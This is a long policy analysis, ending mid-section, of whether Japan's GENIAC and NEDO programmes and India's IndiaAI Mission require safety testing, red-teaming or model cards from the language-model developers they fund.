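# Safety conditions attached to state funding of national language models

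## What is a government paying for, and where can it attach a safety condition?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write and answer questions. A national language model is one that a state funds, wholly or in part, so that it works well in the country's own languages. Japan, India and Singapore all pay for such models. Grantees are the companies, universities and public institutes that receive a grant, a subsidy or computing time from a public programme. Some train a model from scratch, and many adapt one that an American or Chinese company has published.

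Public money comes with funding conditions, which a recipient must meet to obtain or keep it. It is harder to tell whether those conditions cover the model's safety, partly because governments seldom publish their agreements with grantees.

### From base model to derivative model

In February 2026, a team from the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a Japanese public research institute, released a Japanese version of an OpenAI model. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes how the team made it.

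OpenAI had released the original, GPT-OSS, with open weights, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters (the billions of numbers set by training) and run or alter the model. Open weights usually come without the training data or an account of the method. The team used GPT-OSS as its base model, the existing model from which a developer starts. It first put the model through continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of new text. This text came to 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words, nearly half of them from Japanese web pages. Much of the rest was English, mathematics and computer code, included so that the model would keep its older skills. The team then fine-tuned the model, training it more briefly on chosen examples to shape how it answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions to mathematics problems. The result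 is a derivative model, which is one made by training a base model further. A from-scratch model starts from random parameters and contains no other developer's weights.

The training mostly worked. On a test of knowledge about Japan, the smaller version scored 13.0 points higher than its base and the larger one 11.4. But the larger version lost 8.6 points on hard science questions in English, and the team does not yet know why. Further training can change abilities that it wasn't meant to affect, and it can weaken the safeguards that the base model's developer put in. Swallow LLM reports scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and dialogue, but none for safety. OpenAI tested GPT-OSS before this training took place.

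The base model can come from an American or a Chinese company. The same team built its first model on Meta's Llama 2 and later built Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) on a model from Alibaba. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) presents the first model and warns that it may produce harmful, offensive or biased content.

### Why states pay, and why grantees start from foreign weights

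Governments justify this funding first as industrial policy. When Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) opened its funding, it said in *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI* (2023) that Japanese companies need to be able to build foundation models (large general models on which others build applications) in order to innovate and to manage the technology's risks. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, asked for "indigenous" models trained on Indian datasets and received 506 proposals. Singapore wanted engineers who know how to train a model and a model that can handle the region's languages, according to *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator.

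The other worry is dependence on a foreign vendor. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that such a vendor can raise its prices, change how its system behaves or suspend the service, and that whoever owns the model decides how it frames a country's history and politics. Several of these researchers helped build the state-funded models of Singapore and Switzerland, so they have first-hand knowledge of the subject and a stake in it.

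Many grantees build on foreign weights, in good part because adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one. Lu and colleagues report that training a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters takes about 6.4 million hours of specialised chip time. AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, adapted a Llama model of that size to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 chip-hours, a little over one per cent of that. Such counts often leave out trial runs, but including them could not plausibly close the gap.

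Money is not the only constraint, though. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that training a usable model from scratch costs 8 to 14 million dollars on recent chips, which a middle-income state can afford. AI Singapore trained the first version of its model, SEA-LION, from scratch because the licence of the best available open model barred commercial use. It switched to foreign bases once permissive licences became common and the leading developers were training on more text than a government team could lawfully collect. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting open-weight models, argues that sovereignty now depends on the skill to rework such a model and no longer on the capital to train one. That skill is scarce. *Typhoon-S* (2026) describes national projects that struggle to turn an adapted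 base into a good assistant, and sets two requirements for doing so, general usefulness and competence in local tasks, without listing safety separately.

Grantees can build on strong open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and found an average lag of four months in early 2026. A general index is a poor guide to how well a model handles Khmer or Lao, which is why the adaptation is worth paying for. Still, a grantee who downloads one of these models today starts with roughly the capabilities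 that the best public systems had three to six months ago, including any dangerous ones.

### Four forms of support

How much control the state has over the resulting model depends in part on how it pays.

A government can subsidise a project that a company proposes and partly pays for. In Japan's 2023 scheme, a state funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), bought computing in bulk, then covered half of the bill for large companies and a fixed amount for small ones.

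A government can commission research, which means that an agency orders a piece of work and pays for it under a contract. NEDO keeps commissioned work legally separate from subsidies. Its briefing on rule changes, *2025年度から実施する研究開発事業における制度改善等について* (2025), lists amendments to a standard contract for commissioned work and, separately, to its grant rules for subsidies. Safety tests are probably easier to ask for in commissioned work than under a subsidy, because the agency defines the work.

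A public body can also build the model itself. Singapore's S$70 million programme funds SEA-LION and a speech-centred model from the state research agency A*STAR. In Japan, the National Institute of Informatics announced that it had built the LLM-jp-4 models. In such cases the state can instruct the developer directly, and penalty clauses make less sense because both parties belong to the same government.

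The state can also give away computing time or sell it cheaply. The first Swallow model came out of a support programme on ABCI, a supercomputer that AIST runs. Projects can combine these forms of support. GPT-OSS Swallow drew on at least three public sources of research money as well as on ABCI, where NII also trained its own models. A provider of computing time can close the account of a user who breaks the rules, which disrupts a project during training but has little effect afterwards.

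### Six points at which a condition can bite

A Japanese call for proposals from May 2026 illustrates most of the ways a funder can attach conditions. It belongs to GENIAC, the industry ministry's programme for funding AI models, and offers about 24 billion yen for models that control robots. It excludes proposals for language models alone, so it does not show what language-model developers must do. The details below come from NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), the slides from a briefing for applicants.

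**Eligibility.** Applicants must be Japanese companies or universities with a research base in Japan, and must submit a checklist on how they protect technical information. NEDO rejects applicants who do not qualify, and can void an application if it later finds a defect. A safety condition at this stage might require a written test plan, or staff able to carry one out. The only sanction is refusal, but it costs the state nothing and comes before any money is paid.

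Meeting a scoring criterion raises an applicant's chance of selection, but the criterion is binding only if the funder writes it into the award. Suppose a company wins points by promising red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully) and then drops the idea. The state cannot enforce the promise on the basis of the score alone. NEDO's scoring table awards points for novelty, ambitious targets, feasibility, the team's record, publication of results and the route to market. It also has pass-or-fail items, such as respect for other people's intellectual property, which work like eligibility rules because failing one disqualifies the proposal.

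The **award agreement** turns a recipient's promises into duties. NEDO can attach conditions when it selects a project, and recipients must follow its grant rules. Those rules, the *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業費補助金交付規程* (2020), place the money under Japan's general subsidy law, the *Act on Regulation of Execution of Budget Pertaining to Subsidies, etc* (1955). If an applicant's papers contain false information that harms the project, NEDO can cancel the award back to its first day and reclaim the money with a surcharge. It can also demand repayment from a recipient that builds its own computing cluster with the subsidy and then uses the chips for other purposes.

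The call also gives the ministry and NEDO the unusual power to direct, where necessary, which base model a recipient uses. The slides give no criteria for using this power, but it directly affects safety because a derivative model starts with the safeguards and faults of its base. An award for a language model could go further and name a test, a deadline and an official who receives the report. Outsiders would rarely know, because they can read calls and scoring tables but the signed agreements are mostly unpublished. A duty may therefore exist even if the published terms do not list it.

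**Milestone payments.** If a robot project runs for more than a year, NEDO at first commits money for only twelve months, in principle no more than 10 billion yen. After about a year, NEDO checks the project against an interim target and decides whether to continue. Japan has a similar arrangement with a SoftBank-led consortium, which it has promised up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with 387.3 billion in the first year and the rest dependent on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*). A funder who wants test results can hold back the next instalment until they arrive, which is much easier than recovering money that a start-up has already spent. However, most projects under the May call last one year, so they never reach such a review.

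**Public release.** A funder can require testing or a model card before the developer releases the weights. A model card is a published document that states a model's origin, training, intended use, test results and limits. Timing matters most for this kind of condition, because the state cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. It can punish the developer after release, but to prevent the release it must withhold its consent beforehand, if the award gives it that right. Funders often want the weights released early. The SoftBank-led consortium plans to release trained weights within Japan while the project is still running, according to NEDO's project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*.

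**Government purchase.** The state may later become a customer. Japan's robotics strategy, which the briefing summarises, relies on public demand in disaster response, construction and defence to give makers of AI robots steady orders. A ministry that buys a model can require tests whether or not the state funded it, and can refuse to buy or end the contract if the model fails them. It can't use these powers on a developer who never sells to the government.

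### Safety conditions and the rest

A safety condition here means a requirement that the developer find out or disclose how the model can do harm. Testing for dangerous or abusive output, red-teaming and safety documentation all qualify. Lu and colleagues call red-teaming before a release standard practice among the leading commercial developers, so a funder who asked for it would not be asking for anything unusual.

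Most of the conditions in the May 2026 call serve purposes other than safety. They protect intellectual property and trade secrets, keep the work in Japan, get results published and ensure that a partner company has a plan to use the product. Applicants who buy robots abroad must also explain how they will stop the machines from leaking data, and the slides discuss firewalls, closed networks and scans for hidden radio transmitters. This requirement protects Japanese factory data from outsiders. Although it resembles a safety condition, it does not establish whether the model is safe to use.

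IMDA lists a "trusted environment for AI use" among the goals of Singapore's programme and describes SEA-LION as safety-tuned for the region. Neither the goal nor the product description obliges a grantee to do anything.

Funders can be exacting when they care about a subject. The robot call requires every applicant to estimate how much carbon dioxide its project will save and to explain the assumptions behind the estimate. Applicants should also expect a request for a higher figure if the saving looks small for the money. The mechanics of a grant would allow a ministry to treat red-teaming results the same way.

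Some of the expertise needed to write such a condition is already in government, at AI safety institutes. These public bodies write guidance on AI risks, test models, or do both. Their guidance binds a grantee only if a law, call for proposals or award requires the grantee to follow it.

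## Does Japan require safety testing of the language models it funds?

The published guidelines for applicants do not list safety testing as a requirement. The industry ministry (METI) has subsidised AI models through GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) since February 2024. GENIAC's scoring tables of March 2025 and January 2026 have no criterion for safety testing, red-teaming or model cards. Recipients have many binding duties, but these concern technology leaks, exports, bookkeeping and commercial results. In 2026 Japan also began a far larger programme that funds a single domestic model and reviews it several times a year. METI and NEDO describe these reviews as measuring performance.

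### How GENIAC works

GENIAC is legally part of a research programme on mobile networks beyond 5G. METI sets the policy and the budget. NEDO holds the money in a fund, selects recipients, pays them and monitors their progress. Under METI's research plan of June 2024, the ministry can also give recipients instructions when needed to keep the programme running smoothly.

A METI bureau first checks whether proposals fit the policy, then NEDO judges their technical merit with help from outside experts. An internal NEDO committee makes the final choice. NEDO took applications for the latest funding round from late January to 19 March, under the terms in its *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026). METI announced 16 winners on 4 June in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026).

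The state pays half of a large company's eligible costs and two-thirds of a smaller company's or a start-up's. It also covers the full cost of any joint research a recipient does with a university or public institute. Each of the last two rounds had a budget of about 10 billion yen. Divided evenly among 16 projects, that is about 600 million yen each, although NEDO sets no limit per project.

The rules on eligible costs affect which companies can afford safety work. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), which covered the previous round, let companies of every size charge only computing time and outsourced data preparation to the subsidy. In 2026 NEDO kept large companies to those two items but let smaller ones add consumables, outside contractors, general expenses and travel to trial sites abroad. On a plain reading, a large company can charge the computing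 time used for red-teaming, but not an outside testing firm's fee. A start-up could probably charge both. Neither list includes wages, so a company whose own staff test the model has to pay their wages itself.

Projects normally last six months. NEDO allows up to a year if the developer trains a model from scratch and runs a trial with users, and if a committee of outside experts agrees. A team that adapts a foreign model must therefore fit data collection, training and any trial into six months. Developers who train a model from scratch have more safety work to do because the model has no safeguards from an earlier developer. They could use the extra months for this work, but they do not have to do any safety work to get the extension.

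The short schedule also deprives the state of a means of control. METI's 2024 plan provides for a stage gate, a review at which the funder can stop a project, about midway through other projects in the same 5G programme, but it exempts GENIAC. Reviewers next seriously assess a recipient when it applies for another round and they look at the results of its earlier project.

### What the scoring tables reward

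The 2025 table has nine items and the 2026 table has eleven, mainly because NEDO split the item on user trials into three. Neither table gives weights.

| Subject | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the programme (compulsory) | Serves the programme's purpose and does not infringe intellectual property in data or existing models | Same |
| Novelty | New by Japanese and foreign standards, with the prospect of a breakthrough or new value | Same |
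| Performance target | A numerical target, such as a benchmark score, that is ambitious for the money, with a credible way to reach it | Same |
| Feasibility | A realistic schedule, sound estimates of computing and data, and a computing supplier in prospect | Same |
| Team and record | Experience with large models, results of earlier GENIAC projects, users' opinion of earlier models | Same |
| Trials with users | Whether the developer will offer the model to outsiders during the project, and how well it has planned this | Whether there is a trial, how important it is, and whether it takes place with users abroad |
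| Openness | Release of development details, model and code, and how much the developer discloses about its datasets | How much know-how the developer will publish, and how much about the results of a trial |
| Market | Size of the expected market | Same |
| Route to use | A concrete plan for putting the model to use, including abroad | Same |

In the first round of 2026, the ministry judged proposals on nine of the eleven items and left the other two, the market and the route to use, to NEDO.

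Only the compulsory item mentions existing models, and it concerns intellectual property. An applicant can satisfy it by choosing a base model with a permissive licence, even if that model readily gives dangerous answers. An applicant could offer a safety benchmark score as its numerical target, and reviewers might like that, but no item lets them deduct points from a proposal that leaves safety out.

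NEDO's scoring table gives a proposal extra points for including a trial, and further points if the trial is with a company abroad. NEDO defines a trial as putting the model to work in a company, or offering it free to individuals, and collecting feedback. Its examples of feedback are hours saved, accuracy, satisfaction and ease of work. The table therefore rewards developers for getting a model to users within six months, but has no item on what they should check first.

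The 2026 table includes weaker documentation requirements than the 2025 table. In 2025, reviewers considered how fully an applicant disclosed the datasets behind its model and how it had prepared them, which is part of what a good model card contains. NEDO has replaced this broad scoring criterion with a narrower funding condition, a duty to publish know-how. The 2025 criterion was also weak, because NEDO said that year that it would not require publication.

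NEDO uses the table to promote public aims that have little to do with the technology. It adds points for companies with official certificates for promoting women, supporting parents or employing young people, and for those that promise to raise wages.

### Duties that bind a recipient

The most detailed duty in the 2026 guidelines is to guard against technology leaks. Each recipient must identify its core technology, meaning valuable know-how or software that is not public, and restrict access to as few employees as possible. It must try to keep those employees through good pay or promotion, and get a secrecy pledge from anyone who leaves. If a partner company holds some of the technology, the recipient must sign a confidentiality agreement with it and regularly check that it takes similar precautions.

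NEDO enforces these precautions with a checklist, which applicants submit with their proposals and recipients report on again when the agency asks. If the precautions are inadequate, NEDO can demand corrections, and a recipient that refuses may face measures equivalent to cancelling the grant. The precautions also have some safety value when a developer keeps its weights private, because they make the weights harder to steal.

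The next most severe conditions concern **export control**. Recipients need the trade minister's permission before they pass controlled technology to foreigners, which can include giving training, technical advice or a seminar. In projects that METI designates, NEDO may check whether the recipient plans such exports and has staff and procedures to control them. A recipient that violates the export rules can lose all or part of its grant.

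NEDO's guidelines do not require recipients to test their models for safety. As a condition of the grant, recipients must report annually for five years after the project on their efforts to commercialise the result, and NEDO may claim back some or all of the subsidy if the product makes a profit. Recipients must also manage their research data under a government policy and keep proper accounts. NEDO can bar researchers from its programmes for two to ten years if they plagiarise, or if they fabricate or falsify results, including safety scores.

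The duty to **publish know-how** requires recipients to share what they learned, for instance on a technical blog or in a talk, as far as they can make it public. NEDO says that they need not release datasets, code or the model. After a trial, they must describe the customer's problem and the model's effect, again as far as possible. An article that reported only the hours saved would meet this duty, so a recipient could leave out any harmful answers it found.

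NEDO could easily add a safety check to an existing procedure. Under the 2025 terms, recipients had to tell NEDO before they announced results or products, in principle one month before a press release and two months before a press conference. They then had to agree with NEDO on the content. NEDO uses this time to coordinate publicity, and could also use it to read a safety test report.

METI sets stricter conditions in other parts of GENIAC. Its December 2025 plans require developers of robot models to install the system where they intend to use it, such as a factory or a public road, and establish how well it performs and in what range of conditions. This trial comes close to a safety test, because finding that range also shows where the system stops working well. Companies that prepare factory data for AI must publish their methods in enough detail for others to copy them. In May 2026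 METI chose nine such data projects and two robot projects, announced in *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026). Since METI can write stricter clauses, its vague wording on know-how for language models is a choice.

The proposal form, METI's separate note on computing resources, the grant rules and the award may add further duties. NEDO says it can attach conditions when it selects a project, and gives changes to the budget, the team or the method of payment as examples. The state could use such conditions, together with METI's power to instruct recipients, to require a safety test from a particular company without rewriting the call. The guidelines refer applicants to government policies on research integrity, data and export control, but do not mention the AI Guidelines for Business, the state's voluntary guidance for AI companies.

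### The 16 projects of 2026

NEDO publishes a one-page summary of each winning project. The 2026 set, NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発*, gives a partial picture of the base models in use.

| What the summary gives about the base model | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Names a foreign base | 2 | Asilla, Mercari (both Qwen3.5, from Alibaba) |
| Names a Japanese base | 1 | Spectee (PLaMo) |
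| Plans to adapt a model but does not name it | 5 | ABEJA, Elith, ONESTRUCTION, Sakana AI, Sansan |
| Trains from scratch | 1 | Epigenetic AI |
| Does not settle the matter | 7 | biomy, Direava, DubGuild, KDDI, newmo, Preferred Networks, Sherpa & Company |

At least two projects therefore use foreign base models, and the true number is probably higher. Sakana AI plans continued pretraining of a model with about a trillion parameters, which it says would be a first for Japan. If nobody in the country has yet done further training on that scale, a Japanese base model of that size is unlikely to exist. ABEJA and ONESTRUCTION say only that they will use an open model. On the online application form for the 2026 round, applicants state whether they are training from scratch and which cloud company they expect to use, but there is no field for the base model. However, NEDO uses the form to find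 reviewers without a conflict of interest, and applicants describe their technical plans in the proposal.

The earlier round was similar. Of the 24 projects in 2025, which NEDO summarised under the same title, only AIdeaLab named a foreign base model, the Chinese video model Wan 2.1. Others referred to "existing" or open models. Rakuten promised to release its weights but did not name a base model.

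Two of the 16 summaries from 2026 mention safety evaluation. Elith is building a filter that sits between users and a language model at banks and other financial firms. It will block attempts to manipulate the model and stop answers that leak account details or break financial rules. Elith also plans to publish a test set for this kind of safety. Direava is training a model to predict what will happen next during surgery, and plans to evaluate its safety and reliability in line with the rules for medical AI. The summary for newmo, which is developing self-driving taxis, could count as a third. During trials on public roads, newmo will record how often a human has to intervene and how often the car brakes hard.

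Finance, medicine and road transport are all regulated, and Elith intends to sell a product that meets the financial regulator's requirements. These companies would have good reason to test for safety even without GENIAC. The summaries do not indicate that the subsidy prompted the tests.

Sakana AI's project is closer to what most people mean by a language model. The company wants its model to carry out long research tasks and use software tools, and plans to offer it to the Japanese public as a chat service. In its summary, the company promises to examine how practical and reliable the service is, but does not mention red-teaming. Asilla will train its model on eight million clips from security cameras to recognise unusual events in shopping centres and offices. Its three measures of success are recognising such events, understanding their meaning and accuracy at the trial site. The company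 does not mention testing whether the system wrongly flags some groups of people more often than others.

These omissions are weak evidence about any single company. NEDO's template has one column each for the work, the model and how the model will be put to use, so a company could have a thorough test plan and no obvious place to put it. The omissions are stronger evidence about NEDO, which designed the template without a column for risks.

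The variety of projects also makes a uniform test difficult. Epigenetic AI works with chemical marks on DNA, biomy with tumour tissue and Preferred Networks with the properties of materials. A standard set of dangerous questions meant for chatbots would be pointless for any of them. NEDO could still ask every applicant how its model might do harm and how it would detect that harm, much as it already asks each one to set its own performance target. The state does fund some safety research through a NEDO prize contest that has a category for it (NEDO, 2026).

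Five of the 16 winners (ABEJA, Direava, ONESTRUCTION, Preferred Networks and Sansan) had also won in 2025. Their second applications worked like a stage gate, because reviewers could consider the results of the first project. NEDO could ask returning applicants for safety results without making any project longer.

### A model that the state will own

In March 2026 NEDO opened a call for a multimodal model that would handle text, images, video and sound, and eventually the physical properties of real spaces. It offered up to 383.4 billion yen for the first year, about 38 times the budget of a GENIAC round. NEDO chose Noetra, the company behind the SoftBank-led bid, to build and supply the model, and AIST to lead the more exploratory research with institutions in Japan and abroad.

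The programme's basic plan treats dependence on foreign models as a danger. Japanese developers of specialised models mostly build on foreign base models, so NEDO worries that foreign companies' business strategies and their countries' energy supplies could determine how much electricity Japanese AI consumes. NEDO also wants a model that can learn from Japanese factory data without exposing them. The plan does not discuss the safeguards or faults that a derivative model inherits from its base model.

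GENIAC recipients keep the intellectual property in what they make. In this project, the state commissions the work, and NEDO will hold the rights to the main model because it regards the model as infrastructure for Japanese industry and does not want one company to monopolise it. AIST and its research partners keep the rights to their inventions under the usual rule. Owning the rights to the main model gives NEDO much more power than it has over a subsidised start-up, and would put it in a good position to decide when others may have the weights and on what terms.

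The release terms also differ. A GENIAC recipient may keep its model entirely private, while Noetra must supply trained weights widely to Japanese developers and users. METI has set a target of at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030. NEDO's summary of the winning plan mentions "managed" publication that serves transparency and the public interest. This could include safety checks, but the summary does not describe any.

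NEDO's selection criteria for the programme, which fill about a page, contain no item on safety testing. Bidders had to identify the main risks and explain how they would deal with them, but the examples given were technology, data and computing resources, which are risks to the project itself. NEDO also asked for a clear strategy on what to publish and what to protect, taking into account transparency, the public interest and competitiveness. A bidder could have proposed withholding a dangerous model under that item, though nothing in the wording suggests it.

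The programme differs most from GENIAC in evaluation, because the state will review its model repeatedly, whereas most GENIAC projects are over within six months. NEDO will hold annual stage gates, at which outside experts will assess the model whose weights Noetra is to release and decide whether the work should continue. In its evaluation plan of April 2026, METI adds quarterly check-ins and ties the larger reviews to budget decisions about every six months. It intends to publish the results of the larger reviews, subject to confidentiality.

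The experts will mainly measure capability. Under the basic plan, they are expected to use established benchmarks of general knowledge, logical reasoning and reasoning about images and other media, and METI and NEDO are to revise the choice of benchmarks every year as the field changes. METI's other indicators include research papers (30 at major conferences in the first year), private investment and energy efficiency. METI also wants 80 per cent of the state-supported Japanese companies working on AI for robots, factories and vehicles to use the model by fiscal 2030. None of the indicators measures harmful output. By contrast, large emitters in the project must have outside verifiers check their greenhouse gas figures.

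The programme could add safety testing without changing its structure. The yearly revision of benchmarks could introduce a red-teaming score, and one strand of the research concerns evaluation methods. Noetra also works under NEDO's standard contract and special terms written for this programme. These or the signed agreement may impose duties that the call and the basic plan do not mention.

A safety requirement would probably do more good for Noetra's model than anywhere in GENIAC. METI wants other companies to build specialised models on Noetra's weights and to train their own systems on data the model generates. If the model has a dangerous weakness, both routes could spread it through much of Japanese industry, and companies that have downloaded the weights may keep using them after Noetra fixes the fault. METI's target implies a first release by the end of March 2027.

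## Does the IndiaAI Mission require safety testing of the models it funds?

The published terms do not list safety testing as a requirement. IndiaAI asks applicants how they will make their models fair and transparent and protect people's privacy, subjects that Japan's NEDO leaves out of its scoring tables. But the call for proposals contains no specific test, pass mark, red-teaming exercise or model card, so applicants can answer in general terms. IndiaAI also funds safety-testing tools under a separate part of the programme, though no published term requires the developers of its funded models to use them.

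### From 506 proposals to 20 projects

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. The electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) runs the mission through a division called IndiaAI. Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products*, an overview published by the research institute IMPRI, reports that about 19.7 billion rupees are for foundation models.

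IndiaAI opened its call for proposals on 30 January 2025 to start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs. It accepted both large and small models, as long as developers trained them on Indian data. Its experts took proposals in monthly batches, first come, first served. Inc42's *Govt To 'Pause' Proposals For Building AI Foundational Models Post April 22* reported 67 proposals in the first batch and 120 in the second. The total was 506 when the call closed on 30 April, which leaves 319 for the last batch.

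Sarvam AI won the first award on 26 April 2025, before the last batch was complete. Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI followed, and the government announced eight more winners in September. In July 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

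Jain and Thakur (2026), who work in the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, describe the first 12 projects in a white paper.

| Grantee | Project | Planned size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Language model for government and public services | 120, later 105 and 30 |
| Soket AI | Multilingual language model | 120 |
| Gnani AI | Voice model | 14 |
| Gan AI | Text-to-speech model | 70 |
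| BharatGen (led by IIT Bombay) | Multilingual models for text, speech and images | 2 to 1,000 |
| Fractal Analytics | Reasoning model for science and medicine | Up to 70 |
| Tech Mahindra | Model for Hindi and its dialects | 8 |
| Zenteiq | Model for science and engineering | 8 to 80 |
| GenLoop | Three small language models, one of them for content moderation | 2 |
| Avataar | "AI avatars" for farming, health care and government | Up to 70 |
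| Intellihealth | Model that reads brain signals | 20 |
| Shodh AI | Model for discovering materials | 7 |

Only GenLoop's project description includes a safety product, a moderation model called Kavach that is meant to work in all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution. The other grantees could use such a filter, but the published terms do not require them to.

### What applicants had to promise

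Janmabhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, reprinted the call's full English text. The reprint is probably faithful, because Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* quotes the payment clause in the same words, and MeitY's press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), contains a shorter version of the same criteria.

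IndiaAI's experts judged each proposal on its team, technical approach, timetable, uses of the model, ethics, growth prospects and budget. IndiaAI did not publish how much each criterion counted. Under ethics, applicants had to commit to fairness, inclusivity and reducing bias, follow guidelines on data protection, security and ethical AI, and comply with India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, its Information Technology Act and other relevant rules. They also had to explain in a section of the proposal how they would ensure "fairness, transparency, and privacy in the model".

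The two laws apply to a developer whether or not it takes public money. The data protection act, as Jain and Thakur explain it, lets an organisation process personal data only as far as necessary for a specified purpose, and requires reasonable security. The rules under the other act mainly concern online platforms, such as how they must handle manipulated images. A developer could comply with both without testing whether its model gives instructions for making a poison. Writing the laws into the call may let IndiaAI punish a breach through the grant, but it doesn't require a safety test.

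IndiaAI also did not say which "ethical AI guidelines" it meant. India's own AI governance guidelines date from November 2025, after the government had chosen the 12 projects above.

The commitment to reduce bias comes closest to a safety condition. Bias is a real harm in a country with so many castes, religions and languages, and a developer can't sensibly reduce it without measuring it first. But the call doesn't require developers to measure bias or publish the results. IndiaAI could now specify a suitable test, such as Indic-Bias, which Jain and Thakur describe. It covers stereotypes about 85 Indian identity groups, and its makers have already run it on 14 popular language models.

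The rest of the text does not clearly require red-teaming. Applicants had to follow "current industry benchmarks and best practices for model performance", with high accuracy, fairness and robustness, and to plan for continuous evaluation of the model. Best practice might include red-teaming, which Lu and colleagues report is standard among leading developers. But the phrase concerns performance and appears under the heading of scalability, so a company that skipped red-teaming could easily argue that it had met IndiaAI's requirements.

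IndiaAI did not always mention ethics when it explained the call for proposals. *Information webinar on call for proposals for India's foundation AI models*, an official notice for a February 2025 briefing, lists the criteria as team, approach, timetable, uses, scalability and finances, but not ethics. The summary may simply have been hasty, but an official who thought a proposal could be rejected on ethical grounds would probably have mentioned them.

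The call has no rule for or against using foreign weights. IndiaAI wanted models trained on Indian data, and a team can do that by continued pretraining of someone else's model. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official then in charge of IndiaAI, told applicants that they could build on existing open-source models if they could convince the experts, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. He apparently did not specify what would convince them. Officials' use of the words "indigenous" and "sovereign" surely suggests a preference for training from scratch, but for reasons of national independence. The call does not require an applicant who starts from a foreign model to check which safeguards survive the new training.

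Another clause lets developers keep the intellectual property in their models and gives the government a perpetual licence to use them for public purposes. This affects safety indirectly, because a ministry with such a licence might never need to buy the model, and the state would then lose one chance to require a safety test.

### Payment by milestone

IndiaAI supports a team with a grant, computing credits or both, released in instalments as the team reaches agreed milestones. It may later invest more in return for shares, on negotiated terms. Applicants propose the milestones in a project timetable, and the winners sign a funding or investment agreement. A project management and evaluation committee approves the allocations of computing time, according to Sachdeva.

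This arrangement suits a safety condition better than GENIAC's six-month projects do, because IndiaAI could make the next block of chip time depend on red-teaming results. IndiaAI could adapt wording from the Indian Navy, which lists "guardrails, evaluation, red-teaming" among the tasks in its own call for a sovereign model, iDEX's *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*.

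There is no published evidence that IndiaAI has set safety milestones for the models it funds. The call for proposals requires "clear milestones for progress tracking and evaluation" but gives no examples. Ministers mostly report totals when they account for the programme. ANI's report of the July answer in Parliament listed 20 model proposals, 237 projects with subsidised computing, about 9.3 million chip-hours and 15 computing suppliers. The funding agreements are unpublished, so some may well contain a safety milestone, though it would be odd that officials have not mentioned it, since it would reflect well on them.

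How much pressure IndiaAI could apply to developers depends on how much of their computing costs it pays, and the published figures conflict. In January 2025 MeitY promised eligible users of its computing scheme up to 40 per cent of the cost. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* later cited an unnamed person close to the programme who said that developers of foundation models get 100 per cent. An anonymous forum repost of a news report, *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, puts Sarvam's computing bill at 2.47 billion rupees and its subsidy at 987 million, or about 40 per cent. Both percentages could be right if the state gives 40 per cent outright and takes shares in return for the rest. That would fit with Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, which reports that the government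 is to acquire 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam through convertible instruments (securities that turn into shares) linked to its subsidised computing. A stake that small would not give the state enough votes to order a safety test, but an investment agreement could still give it a right to see the results of one.

Most of IndiaAI's computing subsidy goes to a few recipients. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to October 2026. Sixteen approvals for foundation-model builders accounted for 10.58 billion of the 12.75 billion rupees committed, or 83 per cent. They complain, with some justification, that researchers got less than 1 per cent. Because the subsidy is so concentrated, IndiaAI could attach safety conditions to most of it by adding one clause to 16 approvals,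 without burdening hundreds of students and small firms with paperwork.

### Sarvam's models, funded and unfunded

Sarvam is the best-known grantee, and it has worked both ways, adapting a foreign model and training its own.

IndiaAI does not seem to have paid for Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model reportedly based on one from the French company Mistral. *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*, a report in the trade magazine tele.net, lists Sarvam-M and the smaller Sarvam-1 as earlier launches and describes the award as support for a new open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Any safety documents released with Sarvam-M therefore don't show what terms IndiaAI set.

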